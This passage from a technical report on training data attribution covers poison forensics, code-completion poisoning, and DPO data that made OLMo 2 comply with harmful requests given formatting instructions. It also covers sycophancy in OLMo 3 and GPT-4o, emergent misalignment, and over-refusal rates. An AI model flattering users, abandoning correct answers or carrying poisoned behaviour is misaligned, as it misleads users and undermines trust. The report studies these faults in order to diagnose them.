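If no supplier or batch is under suspicion, the analyst may want to find the k training examples whose joint removal would change the target quantity most. Checking every set would take too long. At a microsecond per set, finding the most influential ten of 100 examples would take about 200 days (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026, *Finding Most Influential Sets*).

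The simplest shortcut takes the k examples with the highest individual scores. An adaptive version removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. Hu and colleagues compared the two on a regression problem, a tabular classification problem and a small neural network for digits, and the adaptive version found sets with more influence in all three. It avoids the overshoot in the constant model because, after it removes one 5, the other no longer looks harmful. It can still miss the ten copies if another record has a larger effect on its own, because it removes that record first and cannot put it back.

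Konrad and Kuschnig solve the problem exactly for a restricted case, one coefficient in a linear regression. If xᵢ is the input of training example i after adjusting for other variables, and rᵢ is the gap between its outcome and the fitted value, then removing a set S lowers the coefficient by

Σ xᵢrᵢ / (T − Σ xᵢ²),

where both sums run over S and T is the sum of xᵢ² over all the data. (A negative result means that the coefficient rises.) Removing examples changes the numerator and also shrinks the denominator, which is why the effects don't add up. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect, gives every example the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² and takes the k highest. The actual effect of that set becomes the next guess. This usually settles within about three rounds, and choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

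Konrad and Kuschnig applied the method to seven trials of small loans to poor households. In two of them, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in every trial. Adaptive selection often came close to the largest possible effect with a different set of observations, so two quite different sets can account for a change about equally well. Konrad and Kuschnig call their sets "diagnostic rather than prescriptive", since an influential set may consist of bad records or of valid ones from an unusual subgroup. The method would apply only to a linear approximation of a neural network.

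### Scoring predefined groups

Operators often already have groups of examples, such as the records one clerk entered or the files from one day's import. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduces GGDA, a method that scores such groups directly. It adds up the losses of all the examples in a group and computes one gradient for the total. With 60,000 training examples in groups of 64, this requires computing about 940 gradients instead of 60,000, and each takes roughly as long as a gradient for one example if the group fits in memory. The paper reports that GGDA made influence functions, TracIn and TRAK up to 10 to 50 times faster.

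For influence functions with a fixed Hessian, GGDA's score for a group equals the sum of the individual scores, because gradients add. It is faster than scoring each example separately but no better at detecting joint effects, so it would also predict a rise of 8.3 points for the ten copies. The GGDA framework also covers retraining without each group in turn, which captures joint effects but requires a training run per group.

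When no natural groups exist, the analyst has to create them. Ley and colleagues tried random groups and three kinds of clustering: on the raw inputs, on the network's internal features, and on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's last internal layer. Clustering on gradients worked best. In the most important random groups of 64, about half the examples had positive scores and half had negative scores, so the group total hid both. The most important gradient-based group contained only examples with positive scores.

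Grouping examples loses detail when the aim is to find individual bad records. The researchers changed some labels at random and scored each method by how early its ranking reached them. Checking records in random order scores 0.5 on average. The table shows each method's score and, in brackets, its running time in seconds.

| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
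| Digits (MNIST), TracIn | 0.637 (208) | 0.642 (8) | 0.529 (6) |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), TracIn | 0.700 (558) | 0.705 (32) | 0.707 (24) |
| Text (QNLI), influence function | 0.667 (2,207) | 0.605 (145) | 0.508 (135) |

Scoring examples in groups of 256 did not harm the ranking for the photographs but reduced the other two rankings to little better than chance. An operator can't tell in advance which will happen. A reasonable compromise is to score groups first and then the individual examples within the worst groups, although this will miss a harmful example in a group whose other members are helpful.

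### Clustering live errors by their training examples

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups the live cases instead. It treats two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced both in the same way. Comparing errors directly would require an influence score for every training example on every live case, so the method compresses these scores into short lists of numbers called influence embeddings. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a live case's embedding approximates the example's influence on that case.

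The procedure has four steps:

1. Approximate the inverse Hessian by a product MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ that keeps only a limited number of directions, usually 100.
2. For each live case z, compute the embedding μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).
3. Sort the embeddings into K clusters with K-means, which assigns each case to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats.
4. For each cluster with low accuracy, add up the embeddings of its cases and find the training examples whose embeddings have the most negative dot products with the total. These "opponents" are the most harmful examples for that cluster.

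The right number of clusters is hard to guess, so a second version has the analyst set a minimum cluster size and a maximum accuracy instead, such as 25 cases and 40%. The algorithm keeps dividing the data into three until it finds clusters that meet both limits or the pieces become too small.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,235 models with known weaknesses from rare classes, misleading correlations or wrong labels. They measured what share of the top ten cases in a cluster belonged to the weak group. The method beat Domino, the best earlier approach, in eight of nine combinations of data and weakness. For rare classes in photographs, its share was 65% and Domino's was 40%. On a synthetic benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor. Its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

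They also ran it on a news classifier that made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine clusters with very low accuracy contained more than 90% of these errors. The model classified only 3% of the 452 articles in those clusters correctly.

In another test, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images alone. The model then failed on unmarked X-rays from that age group. In all three runs, the worst cluster consisted of these images, and about 80% of its opponents were marked training examples. The marked examples had correct labels, and one of them alone would have done little harm. As with the hospice records, it is better to correct the examples, by removing the marks, than to delete them.

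To explain a drop in performance, the operator can assign the reference cases to the same clusters and compare the error rates and the share of cases in each. The method can only find kinds of error that occur among live cases with known outcomes.

### Corrupted data as a test case

Deliberately corrupted training data provide a good test of group attribution, because the researcher knows which examples are responsible and each may have little effect alone. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trace a single wrong prediction by a deployed model back to the training data that caused it. They cluster the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then make the model unlearn one cluster at a time. To unlearn a cluster, they train the model further until it gives every class the same probability on that cluster's examples, which takes much less computation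 than retraining. If the wrong prediction persists, the cluster did not cause it, and they discard the cluster. They divide the remaining examples into new clusters and repeat until they can discard no more.

Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across all the attacks they tested. At those rates, a method would find about 194 of 200 corrupted records in an archive and wrongly flag about three clean ones.

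Course slides from Northeastern University raise two doubts about the method. It assumes that the one reported error is typical of what a model learns from the corrupted data, which may not hold for more sophisticated attacks. A model might also learn to give equal probabilities on a cluster without losing what it had learned from that cluster. It would then repeat the error, and the analyst would wrongly rule out a cluster that was responsible.

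More recent methods address settings where this procedure is hard to apply. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace a wrong prediction to the responsible clients, which are groups fixed in advance. For models that complete computer code, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, argue that clustering fails because the corrupted files look like ordinary ones, and that providers rarely keep gradients. Their method, CodeTracer, works from the reported completion and the fine-tuning files alone:

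1. A language model summarizes the unsafe logic of the completion in a structured "fingerprint".
2. A search retrieves the training files that contain the most similar piece of code. It compares single functions rather than whole files, so that a short unsafe passage still counts.
3. The language model judges whether each retrieved file implements the same unsafe logic.

Gao and colleagues report consistently high accuracy against ten attacks. Most of their tests included only 20 corrupted files among 80,000 clean ones, so even wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean files would produce 80 false leads. CodeTracer measures resemblance rather than influence, so a file with the same flaw may have had no effect on the model. Only retraining without the flagged files would show whether they caused the completion.

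*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces errors through a language model's internal representations rather than its parameters. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples with 5% corrupted, its method found the corrupted ones with nearly 100% precision, while methods based on parameter gradients did poorly. However, the corrupted examples were obviously alike because they all contained the same trigger word. Li and colleagues set a harder test, in which the trigger caused the wrong answer only in certain contexts and also appeared in harmless examples. Across their tests, the best target quantity depended on both the attribution method and the type of corruption.

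Ordinary degradation is harder still, because corrupted examples usually push the model toward one error, whereas clerical mistakes and outdated records can cause many different ones. An investigator who finds a harmful cluster should not infer that someone planted it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends treating training data attribution as an indicator of cause rather than proof, and keeping open the possibility that no attack took place.

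### Describing a cluster

A cluster is a list of case numbers, so an operator needs a description of it, such as "business stories that mention a country". Analysts usually write one after reading the cases nearest the cluster's centre and the cluster's strongest opponents, and tabulating the true and predicted labels. If the cases have recorded traits, the analyst can also check which are more common inside the cluster than outside it. A language model can draft the description from the same material.

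Each of these gives a hypothesis about what the cases share. In one of the news clusters, the classifier had labeled all 45 business stories as world news. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may give this label to any text that names a country. But country names may be just as common in the business stories that the classifier gets right. To test the hypothesis, an analyst could replace the names in the 45 stories and run the classifier again, then add country names to business stories it had classified correctly. If neither change affects the predictions, the hypothesis is wrong, even if every story in the cluster names a country.

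The true and predicted labels can also suggest the wrong cause. A second news cluster contained 139 stories, nearly all labeled "science and technology" but predicted as "business". The stories were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues think the labels may be at fault, although the labels and predictions alone would suggest a weakness on technology news.

A cluster may also have no obvious description. One cluster from an image classifier combined vine snakes with analog clocks. Its opponents were mostly pictures of clocks and other dials, and the researchers concluded that the model confused the snakes with clock hands. They acknowledge that the method only identifies the opponents, so the user still has to work out which of their features caused the errors. An analyst could test the clock-hand explanation by painting the hands out of the opponents, retraining the model and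 checking whether it recognizes more of the snakes.

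## Which new data made an updated model worse?

A drop in performance is easiest to trace when it follows an update. As in the hospital example, running the old version on the same cases shows whether the update caused the drop. If it did, the search narrows from the whole archive to the 5,000 added records.

Repeating an update takes less computation than training from scratch, because each repeat starts from the old version. Suppose one faulty import of 150 records made the model worse. The staff could first repeat the update with the records in a different order, to check that the damage was not due to chance. They could then split the records into two halves by source, update the old version on each half separately, keep the half that makes the model worse and split it again. Five rounds would reduce 5,000 records to about 156. But the search fails if both halves make the model worse.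 The damage may then be spread thinly over all the records, or the update may have brought out something the old version had already learned.

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, because developers train them in stages and each stage updates the model. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response. A common method for this stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the accepted response more probable and the rejected one less probable.

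### A flaw from preference training

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a flaw to the DPO stage of OLMo 2, a language model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests they tested, but afterwards it complied with some of them if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, and an AI judge rated 7.63% of the responses as harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. The rate stayed low without the formatting instruction. Safety tests can miss this flaw because they usually present harmful requests without the extra instructions that ordinary users often add.

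The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, the developer collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. In some pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it, though nobody had planted harmful examples. In one of these pairs, the user asks for a medieval-sounding insult, the accepted response calls the target "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected response declines. Many developers would not call that a labeling error, so whether a pair counts as contaminated depends partly on policy.

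### Ranking pairs by direction

Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Xiao and Aranguri use them to compare what changed in the model's answers with what each training pair encouraged. Let a(p, r) be the average activations at one layer over response r to prompt p. The behaviour-change vector for a prompt is

v_b = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀),

where r₀ is the old version's response and r₁ is the new version's. The datapoint vector for a training pair is

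v_d = a(p_d, r⁺) − a(p_d, r⁻),

where r⁺ is the accepted response and r⁻ the rejected one. The behaviour-change vector gives the direction in which the answers moved, and the datapoint vector gives the direction in which the pair pushed them.

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, (v_b · v_d) / (|v_b| |v_d|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With two activations instead of thousands, a behaviour-change vector of (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 with a datapoint vector of (6, 8), 0 with (4, −3) and −1 with (−3, −4). All the activations come from the old version, even for text that the new version wrote. Otherwise the behaviour-change vector would reflect both the change in the text and the change in the model.

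The researchers found the flaw without knowing about it in advance. They computed the similarity between 350 random prompts from real users and 350 random training pairs, then clustered prompts and pairs with similar scores. One cluster linked the new version's bold titles to pairs that favored them, and another linked its longer replies to greetings to pairs that favored wordiness. A third contained harmful prompts that only the new version answered and training pairs that favored compliance. Counts confirmed the harmless changes; for example, the new version used about six times as many bold markers. A person still had to read the clusters and decide which mattered.

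To rank all the pairs for the formatting flaw, the researchers needed a more precise target. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only from the new version and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors to get the target. To check it, they added it to the old version's activations as that version answered. The rate of harmful responses rose from zero to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on prompts without one.

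### Retraining without the suspected pairs

A high score shows that a pair pushed in the same direction as the flaw, but not that it caused the flaw. To test for causation, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected labels, and repeated DPO from the old version. They compared their ranking with random choice, a gradient-based ranking called LESS, and an AI judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each retraining. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

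| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| AI judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63%. Switching their labels cut it by 78%. But switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by about a third, so only part of the 78% comes from choosing the right pairs. Random removal gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than expected from the reported intervals of about half a percentage point. Those intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

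The activation ranking was the worst of the three when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs and the best when they removed 30,000. They suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity and become unreliable for pairs that look less like the target, but they did not test this explanation.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the AI judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 target prompts, which the gradient ranking also used. Finding them required 100 responses from each version to each of the 8,000 prompts, both with and without the formatting instruction, or 3.2 million responses in all.

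Removing pairs did little harm to other abilities. After 30,000 pairs were removed, the score on a mathematics test went from 72.5% to 72.9%. The share of safe prompts that the model wrongly refused rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Switching 30,000 labels lowered the mathematics score to 68.2% and raised wrong refusals to 11.2%. Switching labels at random lowered the mathematics score almost as much, to 68.5%, so that loss seems to come from the number of labels switched rather than from which ones were chosen.

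The researchers also looked for the language models that had written the problematic responses. They calculated what share of each model's accepted responses ranked in the top 3,000, then removed every pair that involved the four models with the highest shares. This cut the harmful rate by 69% with the ranking in the table, and by 85%, to 1.17%, with a variant that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors instead of by their average. The method is imprecise, though, because the four models in the variant's list had written the accepted response in about 92,600 pairs, a quarter of the data, and only 1.2% of those responses ranked in the top 3,000. The researchers report no control that removes four other models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing these four.

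### Tracing a trait instead of an output

An operator may want to trace a trait that appears in many different outputs, such as malice or flattery. Influence functions often use the loss on one response as their target quantity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept Influence* that this favors training examples that merely share the response's wording. They use the trait itself as the target, with f_v(x) = v · a(x), where v is a direction in the activations that represents the trait and a(x) is the activations on input x. The influence formula stays the same, with f_v in place of D.

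In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this response to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also derive faster methods from their formula. By the chain rule, ∇f_v(x) = J_xᵀ v, and the gradient of the loss on a training example z is ∇ℓ(z) = J_zᵀ g, where J records how the activations change with each parameter and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Ignoring the Hessian and treating J_x J_zᵀ as the identity matrix leaves v · g. A method called projection difference replaces g with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter uses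 only the activations on the training response, a(z), and scores each example by v · a(z). For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. Xiao and Aranguri's score resembles these faster methods, since it also compares a fixed direction with a difference in activations.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Such narrow training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Concept Influence lowered the model's "evil" score the most on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well where the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector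 filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in the faulty mathematics dataset.

The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best on a real dataset of conversations with human-written answers. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also gave 67 for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale, so an operator can learn little from them about a model with a serious fault.

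### From features back to documents

A model trained on bad medical advice may start to recommend world domination, even though the advice never mentions it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such traits in pre-training. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful and harmless versions of medical, legal and security advice. Models trained on the harmful versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time.

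The researchers looked for changes inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can often interpret. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant had become more active. Amplifying one of them in a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while amplifying random features had almost no effect in the models where the researchers tried it. This is good evidence that some of these features cause the behaviour.

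The evidence that particular documents produced these features is much weaker. The researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features, and found many stories about villains and domination. But a document can activate a feature without having created it. The documents also came from a substitute collection, because the models' real pre-training data are not public. Fine-tuning models on the retrieved documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The evidence about the documents themselves is therefore only correlational, and filtering a training collection by subject could remove many that did no harm.

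### When the cause is spread across the data

After DPO, OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, became more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and no small set of training pairs seems to explain the change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with an objection such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it.

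Nearly half of the DPO pairs came from a single recipe, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected labels without changing any prompt or response, the rate fell to 0.6%, so the pairs as a whole clearly caused the behaviour.

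The increase in sycophancy would have been hard to predict from reading the DPO pairs. A pattern search of the full dataset found only 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly give in in any of them. Accepted responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so it can transmit a difference between the models that wrote them even if no single response shows it. Across 15 combinations of models, the log ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the responses explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

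Blank and colleagues tried to find the responsible pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. This was not an exact replication, because they took each response's activations from the model version that generated it, a variant of the method that Xiao and Aranguri had found weaker in their own tests. Still, a separate experiment also suggests that the cause is spread across many pairs. About 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the Qwen recipe were enough to produce the full effect, so an operator could delete well over half of the data and still have the problem.

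The update may also only bring out behaviour the old version had already learned. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest reduced the behaviour no more than removing a random 10%. For example, removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to play an assistant with these habits, and that almost any training in that role brings them out.

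Refusing harmful requests was the exception, because training on code did not produce it and removing the top-ranked examples reduced it. The flaw in OLMo 2 also concerned refusal, so Xiao and Aranguri's success may not extend to faults of tone or style.

The attribution methods did work when the cause was concentrated. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and its misalignment rate was 18.7%. Removing half the data lowered the rate to 0% when they chose the examples by an AI judge's ranking, 12.2% when they used EK-FAC influence scores, and 13.9% when they chose at random. Their main experiments used a small sample and a lightweight form of fine-tuning, so full training might behave differently. They also found, surprisingly, that the model used bold just as often after they stripped bold markers from the training data.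 That result is in doubt because a commenter on their post reported, after a quick replication, that stripping the markers from the right data did help.

Researchers also disagree about which training stage makes models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that models are already markedly sycophantic after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often adds little. How developers choose the responses for preference training may explain some of the disagreement. In Tülu 3, another open model, Blank and colleagues found that the official DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy, while DPO on pairs written by the two Qwen models more than doubled it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the responses people themselves preferred are somewhat more validating on average, but often when agreement is appropriate.

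### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

OpenAI attributed the fault to its training signals, not to particular examples. Its models learn partly from rewards, or scores for responses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces an earlier statement that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

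An invented example shows how this can happen without any bad data points. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Every rating may be sincere, and deleting a few thousand of them would not change which answer scores higher.

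This explanation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check it by retraining because they have neither the ratings nor the intermediate models. OpenAI's description of how it trains updates, quoted in Willison (2025), also starts from a pre-trained base model rather than the previous release, so the two versions may have differed in more than the added reward. Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part.

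### Deleting, relabeling or rewriting

Reinstalling the old version is the quickest remedy, but it discards the update's improvements. For OLMo 2, DPO had raised the mathematics score from 53.8% to 72.5% and reduced refusals of safe prompts from 14.4% to 6.8%. Deleting the suspected pairs kept most of those gains.

Relabeling can remove more of the fault than deletion, because each corrected pair then trains the model in the opposite direction. This depends on the new labels being right. A ranking of 30,000 pairs is bound to include some whose original labels were correct, and switching those adds new errors. Relabeling also did less than deletion for OLMo 2 when few pairs were changed. Switching the top 3,000 pairs left the harmful rate at 6.38%, compared with 5.13% after deleting them. An operator who has the resources to review the pairs could switch only those confirmed as mislabeled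 and delete the doubtful ones.

Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this mainly on abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four language models. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained on the data in the same order. One prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar or whether the model did not know them. The original response compared them confidently, while the rewritten one declined to answer.

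Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to abstain made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The researchers then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores are better in both columns of the table. "Helpful" and "harmful" refer to an example's estimated effect on refusal.

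| Change to the selected examples | Harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) | Safe prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete harmful examples | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of helpful examples | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite harmful examples to refuse | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite helpful examples to refuse | 0.880 | 0.252 |

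The rewrites that most improved the handling of harmful prompts also made the model refuse many more safe ones. The researchers attribute this to a target set that was too broad. Rewriting is also weaker evidence about causes than deletion, because the new text can change a behaviour that the original examples did not cause. If rewriting examples reduces a fault but deleting them changes nothing, the operator has found a good place to intervene but not necessarily the source of the fault.

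Deleting or rewriting a short list of pairs would not fix OLMo 3's sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend changing how developers produce the pairs, so that the models that write the accepted and rejected responses are about equally sycophantic. One practical way is to have an AI judge choose responses from a large pool of models. OLMo 3's developer built nearly half of the DPO data this way, and training on that part alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

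## Can a cause be traced when the model shapes its own training data?

The attribution methods described so far assume that removing one training example leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails when a model's decisions determine which data its operator collects. A lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If the lender keeps retraining its model on past loans, removing one early loan from the training data could change which loans it makes later.

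### One default and a hundred missing loans

Suppose a lender's first ten loans to market traders end in six repayments and four defaults. Its model estimates a group's chance of repaying as the share of past loans repaid, which is 60% for traders. The lender requires at least 65%, so it refuses every later trader and the estimate stays at 60%. In fact 80% of traders would repay, and the lender was unlucky with the first ten.

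To measure the effect of one of the four defaults, an analyst could delete it and retrain on the other nine loans. The estimate would rise to 6/9, or 67%. But at 67% the lender would have kept lending to traders. If it had made 100 more loans before retraining, about 80 traders would have repaid, and the estimate would be 86/109, or 79%. The default therefore lowered the estimate by 7 points in the first calculation and 19 in the second, because only the second includes the loans that the lender never made.

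The lender also can't see the harm in its own records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. The input x is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model gives each applicant the score θx, where θ lies between 0 and a fixed limit, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender saw everyone's outcome, retraining would set θ to 0 and it would accept everyone. With any higher θ, it accepts only the +1 applicants, who all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its limit. If the limit is 3, moving θ from 0 to 3 cuts the average loss on the +1 applicants from 0.69 to 0.05 but raises the average loss over all applicants from 0.69 to 2.75.

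A model that could add a constant to every score would avoid this problem, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied real lending, using rare data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They warn that tests on previously accepted applicants overstate a model's performance. Training on guessed outcomes for refused applicants brought only modest gains. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and they estimate that using the corrected evaluation to set the acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8%.

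### Replaying and rerunning

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, defines the two calculations precisely. A learner goes through T rounds. In round t it has an interaction z_t and then updates its parameters. For the lender, an interaction consists of an applicant, a decision and any outcome. Each interaction normally has a weight of 1. A weight of 0 means the interaction took place but the learner did not train on it, so the lender still lost the money on the default.

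Replaying keeps the whole record and changes only the weight of interaction t. If F is the target quantity, θ the final parameters and θ′ the final parameters with the weight set to 0, the replay effect is

F(θ′ given z₁, …, z_T) − F(θ given z₁, …, z_T).

Rerunning keeps the record only up to round t and lets the changed learner collect the rest. The effect is

E′[F(θ′) given z₁, …, z_t] − E[F(θ) given z₁, …, z_t],

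where E averages over the later data that the original learner might have collected, and E′ over those that the changed learner might have collected. Rege calls this second quantity the conditional interventional effect.

If later data do not depend on the learner, as with a fixed archive, the two averages cover the same data. The rerun effect then equals the average replay effect. Otherwise, for a small change in the weight, the rerun influence has an additional term:

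average replay influence + Σ (rate of change in the probability of c) × F(c).

The sum runs over every possible continuation c of the record, and F(c) is the target quantity that the original learner would reach on c.

This term can reverse the sign of the result. Rege proves it for a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and sees the reward only for its choice. Suppose option A always gives a reward and option B gives one 90% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing A. It chooses A, receives the reward and raises the probability to 50%. The target quantity is the probability of choosing A after a second round. The table shows the results of his update rule with a step size of 1.5 in that round.

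| Second round | Chance, original learner | Chance, first reward ignored | Final probability of A, original learner | Final probability of A, first reward ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| B, reward | 45% | 67.5% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| B, no reward | 5% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The original learner ends with an average probability of 52.3% of choosing A. Replaying without the first reward combines the original chances with the changed results and gives 52.8%, so the reward seems to have slightly hindered learning A. Rerunning also uses the changed chances and gives 29.6%. The first reward helped a great deal, because without it the learner would have chosen A half as often in the second round.

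The two answers converge when the learner changes slowly. Rege proves that the gap between them shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no option's probability is close to 0 or 1. The lender's cut-off violates this condition, because a single record can switch its decision for a whole group.

### What logs can identify

A more detailed log does not generally solve the problem. Rege's main theorem is that an analyst could know how likely every continuation was under the original learner, and what result the changed learner would reach on each one, and still be unable to determine the rerun effect.

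The proof uses a second round whose outcome is either 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−γs)), where s is the learner's state and γ measures how strongly the environment responds to it. The original learner is at s = 0, so the probability is 50% whatever γ is. Ignoring the first interaction would put the learner at s = −1, where the probability would still be 50% if γ is 0, but only 2% if γ is 4. The log gives no way to distinguish these cases, because the original learner was always at s = 0.

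Attribution from logs is still possible under four conditions:

- The model affects later data only through its own actions. For the lender, this means that the model has no influence on who applies or on whether a given borrower repays.
- The analyst knows the update rule and the probability of each action the model could have taken.
- The original model had some chance of doing anything that the changed model might do. This condition is called overlap.
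- The analyst can calculate the target quantity for the changed model from the logged data.

The analyst can then reweight the logged continuations. Each one receives the weight

Π π′(a given x) / π(a given x),

where the product runs over the later decisions, π is the original model's probability of action a in situation x, and π′ is the changed model's. Suppose the original model approved 5% of traders at random and the changed one would approve 95%. A continuation with one approved trader gets a factor of 19 for that decision, and one with three gets 6,859. The estimate is right on average, but a few records can dominate it.

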